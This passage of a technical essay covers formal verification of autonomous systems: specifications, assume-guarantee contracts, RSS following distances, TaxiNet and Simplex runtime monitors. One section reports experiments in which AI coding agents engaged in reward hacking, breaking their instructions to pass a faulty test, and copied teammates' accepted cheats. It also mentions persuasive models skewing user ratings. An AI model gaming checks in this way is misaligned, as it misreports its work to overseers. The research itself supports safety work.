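A specification can also be limited to the critical property. In a companion benchmark, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line for 16 seconds. This requirement takes a minute to review and depends on few facts about the airport. Like Raft's safety properties, though, it doesn't require the system to make progress, so specifications often add a goal that the system must reach.

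### Declaring where the system may operate

Regulators of self-driving cars rely on the operational design domain, the conditions in which a manufacturer intends the system to work. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended), these conditions may include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

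UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June. One of them, draft Regulation 185, reached the Secretary-General on 28 July and must then go through a six-month period before it counts as adopted, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley on an earlier draft, lists what manufacturers must describe. The table adds traffic laws and driving habits, which also matter when a car moves to a new area. It also gives a rough judgement of what a car can check while driving.

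| Entry | Can the car's sensors check it? |
|---|---|
| Geographic limits | Yes, with satellite positioning and a map, though tunnels block the signal |
| Road type and speed limit | Mostly, from the map and road signs, though a lorry can hide a temporary sign |
| Lighting | Mostly, but low sun can dazzle the camera |
| Weather | Partly: sensors detect rain and cold but may miss a patch of ice ahead |
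| Road condition | Partly: the car can measure grip only where its tyres already are |
| Other road users | Only the ones it detects |
| Local traffic laws and driving habits | No |

Some of these checks fail in the same situations as the driving system. The European regulation gives low sun glaring into cameras as an example of a critical scenario, and a dazzled camera is unreliable for judging whether the light is acceptable. Similarly, if the domain excludes roads with pedestrians and the car fails to detect one, the check will wrongly indicate that the car is still inside its domain.

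Traffic laws and habits need checking before deployment. A proposal for the UN guidance would require a manufacturer to amend its safety case (the documented argument that the vehicle is safe) before operating where traffic laws or habits differ from those it has shown it can handle. The proposal is listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The UN rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

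A list like this does not yet define the input domain of a theorem. A theorem about a camera-based network needs a set of images, and the phrase "light rain" does not specify which images belong in it. Aviation has a related problem. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that the European aviation regulator's framework gives only limited guidance on turning operating assumptions for a whole system into requirements for its machine-learning parts.

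### Describing weather and light with a learned model

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) directly describes image changes that follow from geometry, instead of using the usual limit on how much each pixel can change.

Fog has no such convenient formula, but a generative model can learn to add it to photographs. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, put a model of this kind into the specification itself. In simplified notation, the input domain around a photograph x is

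S(x) = { G(x, z), for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

G is the generative model, z is a short list of numbers that controls the change, and δ limits its size. The classifier must give the right answer on every image in S(x). Because G is also a neural network, the verifier can join it to the classifier and treat the pair as one network with input z.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 small photographs that their classifier had labeled correctly. Given 20 minutes for each photograph, the verifier certified 84 of them with fog at δ = 0.1, 64 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.5. With changes in brightness, it certified 97, 96 and 86 at the same values of δ.

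It is hard to say how much fog δ = 0.2 represents, because the number does not correspond to metres of visibility and the model scales it separately for each photograph. A manufacturer therefore could not copy it into an operational design domain.

Akinwande and colleagues deal with this by training a model whose controls are physical quantities, each with a stated range. They call it a world model, but it only generates what the camera would see. Separate equations describe the car's motion. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. The car was provably safe in 4,677 cells and could crash in 3,498. The other 1,825 were undecided, nearly all because the researchers had not yet analysed them.

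In about 31% of the grid, a car cannot stop in time even with full braking from the first moment, so crashes there do not show a fault in the neural networks. One such case is a car travelling at 30 metres per second with the obstacle 40 metres away.

All these results are about generated images. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state the assumption needed to carry such a result over to a real camera:

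for every state s and every real condition ω, some z satisfies ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

Here h is the real camera and g is the generative model. In words, every image the camera can take lies within ε of an image the model can generate. If the verifier allows for an error of ε around each generated image, its set of reachable states includes every state the real system can reach. A proof that this set is safe then covers the real system.

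Ma and colleagues combine this with sampling. They draw N starting states from the distribution in use and verify each one against all the conditions that the model can generate. If V of them pass, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

probability of a safe run ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

With 950 passes out of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.907. The calculation accounts for the limited number of starting states, but the bound is valid only if the assumption about images is true.

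Ma and colleagues say that in practice the assumption requires enough training data and a sufficiently rich model. That is reasonable advice for building the model, but no finite collection of photographs can prove a claim about every possible image, while a single photograph that no generated image comes close to would refute it. Raising ε makes the assumption easier to satisfy but the proof harder to complete.

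Akinwande and colleagues do not prove any such link to a real camera. They trained and tested their model on simulated 32-by-32-pixel images. For colour images, its output scored 0.823 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, compared with 0.489 for the older model. This makes the new result more informative, but the model could still reproduce a rare condition badly despite a high average score. They also replaced the benchmark's original distance-estimating network with a simpler one that was easier to verify, so the result does not cover the original.

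### How often researchers state their assumptions

Few papers state an assumption as plainly as Ma and colleagues do. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) studied 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand, tried to write each assumption as a formula, and recorded which kinds of terms the formula needed.

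Terms for uncertainty, such as probabilities and distributions, made up 14.1% of the 2,299 terms recorded. Terms for neural networks made up 1.7%, or about 39 mentions. These shares make the omissions look more extreme than they are, because the average assumption has more than five terms. If the researchers counted each kind of term at most once per assumption, about 9% of the assumptions mention a neural network. By the same reasoning, between 36% and 77% mention uncertainty.

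The subjects of the assumptions are better evidence of a gap. Over half of the labels assigned to them concern the mathematical model, while sensing and perception together account for 8.5%. Assumptions about perception were especially rare in safety guarantees, even though missing an obstacle is an obvious way for a robot or car to become unsafe.

Li and colleagues argue that such omissions make guarantees hard to compare or to reproduce with different sensors. When a guarantee fails, nobody can tell whether the neural network caused the failure. A fixed limit on a disturbance also does not show how likely the disturbance is to exceed it.

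They recommend that researchers state which starting conditions a guarantee covers, test the assumptions about sensors, and give measurable properties of any neural network, such as how fast its output can change. For uncertainty, they suggest the form

Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Ω describes chance events while the system runs, and α is the accepted risk of failure. D describes chance in data collection, and δ is the accepted risk that unlucky data produced a false bound.

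One of the surveyed papers gives the usable sensor assumption that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. Unlike the assumption that "the sensors are reliable", it can be checked by a program that counts missing measurements.

The study is limited because its coding involved judgement, its sample favours papers with explicit guarantees, and some papers may have left out assumptions to save space. It also describes only what researchers publish, which may differ from what companies write in internal documents.

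### Detecting an empty specification

Even a carefully written specification can require almost nothing. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. For the list 5, 3, 7, the right answer is 7, and the table shows which other answers three possible specifications allow.

| Specification | 7 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
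| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| The same, and the result is in the list | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

A program that always returns 0 provably meets the weakest specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example and measures how often AI-written proofs lack a clear link to a requirement.

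Researchers rebuilt a pipeline that others had published in 2025, using Claude Opus 4.7 to write programs in Dafny. Dafny is a language with a built-in verifier, and a line beginning with "ensures" states what must be true of a program's result. On 164 short programming problems with ten attempts each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any "ensures" line, and 1.9% had one that referred to a requirement defined in the separate specification.

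The verifier was working correctly. The example in the pipeline's prompt had no "ensures" line. Instead, it listed expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. So for most programs, the verifier had proved basic facts, such as that the program finishes, but not that the answer is right.

Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. A line such as "ensures result == 2 * x" specifies exactly what the program must do, but it fails their check because it doesn't refer to a separate definition. A specification that refers to a requirement that is always true would pass, even though that requirement doesn't constrain the program.

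Their pipeline rejects any component without such a reference. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the tests or in translating the programs from Dafny to Rust could also contribute.

Sometimes a property in a specification only repeats a definition. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter article from March 2026, describes an AI-written model in which a system may import data if the data are signed or if the policy allows unsigned data. One property to check was that the system may not import unsigned data when the policy forbids it. This follows from the definition, so the check can reveal little beyond a typing mistake. The article argues that formal methods are most useful for properties that can fail when several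 processes run at once or when an error appears many steps after its cause. Language models have improved since March, but a reader can check any specification for this fault.

The most direct remedy is negative testing, in which someone lists wrong answers, such as 0, 5 and 100 above, and checks that the specification excludes them. Post2Exe automates this by turning the specification into a small program and running it on right and wrong answers. Vempaty and colleagues took 1,316 programs that they had verified and that had passed the hidden tests, then applied a set of checks that includes Post2Exe. Only 535 (41%) passed all the checks, so a correct program often comes with an inadequate specification.

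Another way to catch a weak specification is to break the program on purpose and run the verifier again. If someone replaces the body of the maximum program with "return 0" and the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak. A person has to check each altered program that passes, however, because some changes are harmless, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least" when comparing two numbers, which leaves the maximum the same. A failed proof doesn't establish that the specification rules out the altered program, because the verifier may only need new hints for the changed code.

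The assumptions also need to be checked to make sure they can all hold at once. If an operational design domain allows only motorways and only speeds below 50 km/h, in a country where motorway traffic must go at least 60 km/h, no lawful journey satisfies it. Any claim about lawful journeys in that domain is then true, including both that the car never crashes and that it always crashes. Engineers can check for this by looking for a realistic case that meets all the assumptions, or by using the verifier to try to prove something false from them.

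These tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to look for, so people still have to read the specification. Wu and colleagues recommend that people inspect both the generated images and the counterexamples. If the verifier finds a foggy street sign that the classifier misreads, a person can judge whether it looks like real fog. If it does, the classifier needs to be improved. If it looks like a grey smear, the fault is in the generative model, and the specification has to change before another proof is worth running.

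## Splitting a guarantee into assumptions and promises

A car or a team of AI agents usually has too many parts for a single proof, so engineers prove a separate statement about each part, based on assumptions about the others. A contract consists of an assumption A about a component's environment and a promise G that the component meets while A holds. The environment includes the other components, so one component's promise can satisfy another's assumption.

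Computer scientists developed this way of reasoning for programs that run at the same time. In the early 1980s, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published proof rules for processes that exchange messages, and Cliff Jones did the same for programs that share memory. In the 1990s, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport showed when these guarantees can safely depend on each other in a circle. Albert Benveniste and colleagues later combined these methods in a general theory of contracts.

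### How contracts combine

A component satisfies a contract if everything it can do in an environment that meets A also meets G. Suppose a car has these two components:

| Component | Assumption | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | Visibility of at least 100 metres | An error of at most 2 metres |
| Brake controller | A distance error of at most 3 metres, and a dry road | The car stops before the obstacle |

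Composition gives a contract for the pair:

Promise: (if A₁ then G₁) and (if A₂ then G₂).

Assumption: the weakest condition that, together with this promise, implies A₁ and A₂.

"Weakest" means that the condition rules out as few environments as possible. Here the condition is visibility of at least 100 metres and a dry road. It does not include the controller's assumption about the distance error because the sensor's promise implies it.

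One contract refines another if it assumes no more and promises no less. A sensor that needs only 60 metres of visibility and errs by at most 1 metre refines the one in the table, so an engineer can install it without repeating the controller's proof. An equally accurate sensor that needs 200 metres of visibility does not, because it may fail in conditions where the old one worked.

Composition always leaves some assumptions that no component can guarantee, such as that the road is dry, and these need evidence from outside the proof. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (2023) divides a taxi's software into components that choose a route, plan a path and follow it, but assumes that the road map is accurate. Li and colleagues observe that assume-guarantee frameworks treat assumptions as statements to prove, not as links to an informal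 world.

### When circular reasoning works

Two components often depend on each other. Suppose one outputs x and the other outputs y. Both values start at 0, and at every step each component copies the other's previous value. Each component therefore keeps its own output at 0 as long as the other's output has been 0 so far.

Both values therefore stay at 0 forever, even though each promise relies on the other. Both start at 0, and if both have been 0 up to step n, each component can only copy a 0 at step n + 1.

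The same reasoning fails for promises that something will eventually happen. Each component also satisfies the contract that if the other's value eventually becomes 1, its own does too. Together, these contracts don't guarantee that both values eventually become 1. Both stay at 0 because each becomes 1 only after the other does.

The circular argument also depends on the delay. If each component copies the other's current value and nothing fixes the starting values, x and y can both be 1 from the beginning. Each component still satisfies "if the other value is always 0, mine is always 0", but the conclusion that both are 0 is false. A circular argument therefore needs every promise to hold for one step longer than its assumption has held, including at the start. Abadi and Lamport's rule includes this extra step and requires the assumptions to be safety properties.

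### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for automated driving that works like contracts between road users. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that no one can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because the cars around it on a motorway could all close in. RSS is instead meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, assuming other drivers behave reasonably.

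For two cars in the same lane, the rear car must keep a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B), or 0 if this is negative.

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time, and afterwards it brakes at b or more. The front car is assumed to brake no harder than B.

The proof takes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at B while the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and then brakes at only b. Since b is smaller than B, once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so comparing the stopping distances is enough.

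Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the safe gap is 79.1 metres.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 metres and the rear car needs a gap of 90.4 metres. If the rear car kept the prescribed 79.1 metres and braked at 4 m/s², it would hit the front car at about 34 km/h. It might still avoid the crash by braking harder, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

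A more cautious assumption requires a longer gap between cars. With no limit on the front car's braking, the formula treats that car as already stationary and requires a gap of 135.4 metres, or 4.5 seconds of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and want regulators to set reasonable values. The theorem holds for every value of B, so it provides no basis for choosing one.

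The guarantee extends to a whole journey by induction. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car responds until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it cannot collide with the front car in the meantime. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the rule for this direction of travel with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes how the contracts support one another. A car's safety proof assumes that others drive responsibly, so the car must also drive in a way that others can rely on. With the numbers above, the middle car in a line of three must brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid hitting the car in front, but at no more than 8 m/s², because the proof for the car behind assumes that limit. Braking at 10 m/s² in an emergency might prevent the middle car from crashing into the one in front, but the guarantee for the car behind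 would no longer hold.

Some promises that sound sensible cannot all be kept at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a further duty to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind. A car that was also too close to a braking car in front would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Their actual rules only limit how much a car may accelerate, so the car can work out a limit for each nearby car and obey the lowest.

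IEEE Standard 2846 (2022) defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions that developers of such safety models must consider. The standard helps manufacturers agree on their contracts, but human drivers may brake harder than the agreed limit.

### Calculating the weakest assumption

With RSS, the researchers chose the assumptions and then proved the promise. Researchers can also fix the promise and calculate the weakest assumption under which it holds. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The property P requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction.

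They split the system into M₁, the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂, the camera and the network. The proof rule is not circular:

If M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

M₂ is too complicated to verify, so the researchers calculated A from M₁ alone. A is the weakest assumption if, for every possible M₂,

M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P if and only if M₂ satisfies A.

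In the simplest version, they divided the taxiway into three zones (left, centre and right) and the heading into three directions. They first confirmed that M₁ is safe when every estimate is right. Then they allowed any estimate at all, and a program worked backwards from failure:

1. Mark every state in which the aircraft violates P.
2. Mark every state from which the aircraft can reach a violation before the network gives another estimate.
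3. Forbid every estimate that leads to a marked state. The sequences of estimates that remain make up A.

For example, if the aircraft is in the right-hand zone and heading right, only a left turn keeps it safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates: the correct one and two harmless errors, "right zone, straight ahead" and "centre zone, heading right". If errors in position and heading are independent, as the researchers' model assumes, their measured error rates imply that TaxiNet gives the exact answer in this case about 31% of the time and a safe answer about 74% of the time. So the weakest assumption is much easier to meet than perfect accuracy, but the network still fails it about one time in four here.

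The calculation is still practical with finer divisions. With 303 possible estimates, M₁ has 92,709 states but the assumption has only 301, and a laptop calculated it in 82 seconds.

That assumption mentions only the estimates, because nobody knows the aircraft's true position during operation. It relies on tracking the steering commands from a known starting point. A network that always output "centre zone, straight ahead", whatever the camera showed, would satisfy it, because in the model an aircraft that starts on the centre line and never turns stays there. A real crosswind could push it off. So the assumption is the weakest one only for the modelled aircraft, and someone still has to justify the model.

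Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images rather than proving that it satisfies A. They calculated that the probability of violating A approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The assumption is still useful because a runtime monitor can stop the aircraft when the network's estimates violate it.

The error rates also depend on the light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that, for one combination of position and heading, TaxiNet's estimates were right 964 times and wrong 92 times in bright conditions, and right 499 times and wrong 648 times in dark conditions.

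### Reusing a component outside its assumption

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) is about a European rocket that broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. Ariane 5 reused the Ariane 4 software that tracked the rocket's motion. One function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be at most 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the unit running the software shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and failed at almost the same moment.

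The function therefore assumed that the number would fit into 16 bits, which was true for Ariane 4's trajectory but not Ariane 5's. A refinement check would compare the old assumption with the new trajectory. But according to BTW Media, the specification for the motion-tracking units left out Ariane 5's trajectory data, and the closed-loop tests simulated the units' outputs instead of using the real units. Ariane 5 did not need the function after lift-off.

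A backup helps when one unit breaks down at random. It does not help against a false assumption that both units share.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

The statement "if A then G" is true whenever A is false, so a controller can satisfy it by making A false. This is a practical problem in synthesis, where a program constructs a controller automatically from a specification. Suppose a robot must satisfy

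if people open the door again and again, the robot delivers parcels again and again.

The robot can park against the door and stop anyone from opening it. The assumption is then false, so the robot satisfies the specification without delivering anything.

Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer observed in 2015 that synthesised systems tend to behave like this, and ranked controllers by how well they cooperate with their environment. In 2019, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck published a synthesis method that prevents this behaviour for a widely used class of specifications. The controller must leave the environment able to fulfil its assumptions in every situation that can arise. A robot parked against the door fails this requirement, but one that waits beside the door can meet it. The method needs four nested loops of calculation, one more than the standard method.

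A simpler remedy is to make assumptions only about things the component cannot influence. The TaxiNet calculation does this by treating the aircraft's position as an input the network must accept. Otherwise, the calculation could produce an assumption that a network satisfies by not registering a dangerous position.

This remedy is harder to apply when a system influences people. For example, a language model that becomes more persuasive can falsify Lee and colleagues' assumption that users rate its answers correctly.

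### Components that work alone but not together

A component may also pass its own tests and then fail because of what other components produce. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on AI coding agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written for particular test inputs and told agents to report tasks they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

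Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Testing an agent alone supports, at best, the contract "if the record contains no accepted cheat, the agent rarely cheats". "Rarely" is too weak to guarantee that the assumption holds for a whole team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one cheats, and the assumption then fails for the others. The circular argument about x and y worked only because both values always stayed at 0.

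Small differences in wording also mattered. The team instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had nothing to copy. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% did if it was labeled "accepted".

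Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

The effect varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents in the study. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the figures may not apply to other work. They are still strong evidence that a low failure rate for one agent does not establish that a team's rate will be low.

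### Probabilistic contracts for language-model agents

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes surrounding a language-model agent with three layers of checks. A user layer compares the agent's plan with its instructions and with policy before the agent acts. An operational layer checks whether current conditions are inside the operational design domain. A functional layer limits movement and force while the agent acts. Each layer assumes what the previous one promises. In the paper's example, a caregiver sends a robot to three rooms in a care home, and the operational layer blocks one of them because a clinical procedure is under way there.

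The layers keep their promises with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Even if nobody knows how the failures overlap,

probability that all three promises hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

With the illustrative values 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the bound is 0.77. If we also know the probability that each layer succeeds on plans that have passed the earlier ones, multiplying those probabilities gives the exact answer, 0.857 in the example.

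Another of the proposal's "lower bounds" is actually an upper bound, because it adds the probabilities that two layers fail together but leaves out the correction for all three failing at once. In the example it gives 0.830, while the exact formula gives 0.826 and a correct lower bound would be 0.81. The two formulas that Bensalem and colleagues call exact also disagree, at 0.826 and 0.857, so the example's figures cannot all be true of one system. These mistakes are easy to repair, but anyone who used the published bound could overstate a system's safety.

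Finding the probabilities is the harder problem. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the steps of an agent's run are not independent, that layers built on the same language model may fail together, and that the probabilities must be estimated again whenever the model changes. By the ratio rule, a bound of 0.77 guarantees nothing once some inputs are about 4.3 times as likely in use as in testing.

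They argue that three layers are necessary because information becomes available at different times. A check on a plan cannot use sensor readings that do not exist yet, which is a good reason to check a robot at several stages. But they concede that a single component could make the three checks in turn, and count this as three hidden layers. The argument therefore bears more on when to check than on how many components to build. An agent that only writes code also has no movement or force for the functional layer to limit.

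Bensalem and colleagues also want contracts whose promises weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly false. This can work with physical quantities, as in RSS, where the rear car needs 11.3 metres more if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. A similar rule for an agent's plans would need a measure of how much two plans differ in meaning, and the researchers say no suitable measure exists yet.

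The proposal includes no experiments and covers only single agents. Its user layer checks a plan against one person's instructions but does not check what other agents send. In Vaid's teams, agents learned to cheat from their teammates' work, and these contracts would not prevent cheating from spreading that way.

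## Monitoring the assumptions while the system runs

An assumption such as "the road is dry" may be true when a car sets off and false ten minutes later. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports or blocks violations of a stated condition. If that condition is a proof's assumption A, the monitor can change the guarantee from

safe if A holds throughout

to

safe until an alarm, and safe afterwards if the fallback works.

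The fallback is a simpler way of running the system, such as braking to a halt. The second guarantee is more useful when nobody can promise in advance that A will hold. But the alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work, and the fallback must not depend on the assumption that failed. For example, braking hard helps little if the alarm went off because the road is icy.

### The Simplex architecture

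The standard design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It lets engineers use a controller that nobody can verify, such as a neural network, in a system with a safety guarantee. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its four parts: an untrusted controller that normally operates the system, a fallback controller that can take over, a monitor that checks how close the system is to danger, and a switch that selects which controller's command takes effect.

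The design relies on a distinction between allowed and recoverable states. A state is allowed if it breaks no rule at that moment. It is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system in allowed states from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is allowed, but it is not recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

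In each cycle, the system goes through these steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the system would reach by the next cycle.
3. If that state is recoverable, the switch lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the switch uses the fallback's command.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in a recoverable state. If the switch accepts the command, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has checked it. If the switch rejects the command, the fallback keeps the system in a recoverable state. The system therefore never leaves the recoverable states, all of which are allowed. The proof requires no assumptions about the untrusted controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it without a new proof.

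Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. The fallback brakes at 8 m/s², the untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the monitor runs ten times a second. During one more cycle of acceleration, the car would travel 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s, and it would then need 25.5 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback no later than 27.5 metres from the obstacle. If the alarm came at 10 metres, the car would not yet have broken any rule, but it would hit the obstacle at 56 km/h even with the fallback braking.

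Some monitors use a fixed safety margin instead of predicting the result of each command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method that shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a cycle lasts. The switch acts as soon as the system leaves the smaller region.

The monitor's calculation also relies on assumptions. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², a car that switches to the fallback at 27.5 metres can hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h, even though every component has met its specification. *Certified Control* (2021) treats the fallback and the switch as a small trusted base, which is easier to examine than a neural network. The guarantee applies only while both keep running, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating system fault can crash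 either one.

The fallback need not be verified if the system always keeps a checked plan in reserve. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the fallback's proposals while it runs. Each proposal is a whole manoeuvre meant to end somewhere safe. A proposal that passes the check replaces the stored one, and if it fails, the system can carry out the stored manoeuvre. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16 fighter aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably did not collide.

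The manoeuvre must end in a state where the system can remain. A car can stop, but an aeroplane needs something like a circle in clear airspace. Such a state is harder to define for a software agent, because stopping it halfway through a database change may leave the data in a worse state than finishing the change or never starting it.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines the Simplex design with contracts. Each component has its own switch, and the switching condition follows from what the component assumes about the other components.

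### Checking that the proof applies to the real system

A Simplex monitor uses a model of the car to decide whether a state is recoverable, but it does not check whether the model is right. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer (2016), is designed to check this. It starts from a finished proof and derives the conditions that measurements must meet for the proof to cover the running system.

The proof has the form

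A → [α*]S.

Here α models one round of the system's operation, including the controller's decision and the motion that follows. The star means any number of rounds. The formula means that if A is true at the start, S is true after every possible run of the model.

At run time, measurements are taken before and after each round. ModelPlex checks whether some run of α leads from the first measurement to the second. Using steps that are proved correct, it converts this check into an arithmetic formula that a small computer can evaluate in every round. If the formula is always true, the model allows the measured run, so S holds for it.

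Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses a bouncing ball as an example. The ball starts at rest at height H, no energy is lost, and S requires it to stay between the ground and H. While the ball is in the air, the model keeps the quantity

2gx + v²

constant, where x is the height, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. Take g as 10 m/s² and H as 5 metres. The quantity is then 100, and at a height of 3.2 metres the ball should be falling at 6 m/s. If the sensors report 7 m/s, the quantity is 113 and the check fails. Something has pushed the ball, and with that much energy it could bounce to 5.65 metres. The alarm comes on the way down, before the ball has risen above its limit.

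An exact check would raise an alarm for almost every real ball, because air resistance makes the quantity fall slightly. This fall is harmless, since a ball that loses energy stays below H. An engineer can avoid these alarms by proving S for a model that lets the ball lose energy, so that the monitor reports only increases. As with specifications that leave behaviour open, a more permissive model makes the proof harder but covers more real situations.

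A monitor must make similar allowances for measurement error. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors do not fully reveal their state. If the speed sensor can be wrong by 1 m/s, the true speed could be 6 m/s when the sensor reads 7, so that reading alone cannot justify an alarm.

The monitor can check a controller's decision before it takes effect, but it can detect changes in the surroundings only after they happen. The design therefore has to limit how much can go wrong between measurements and leave enough margin for the fallback to work.

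Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended the method to programs that run on ordinary robot hardware. They used three theorem provers to connect the model to the finished program. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment matches the model, and the monitors check this while the robot drives.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best field evidence for alarms with an automatic fallback comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has been in service on F-16s since 2014. In this system, the pilot is the untrusted controller. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

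The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the path touches a safety buffer above the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The trigger therefore depends on whether recovery will remain possible, not on altitude alone.

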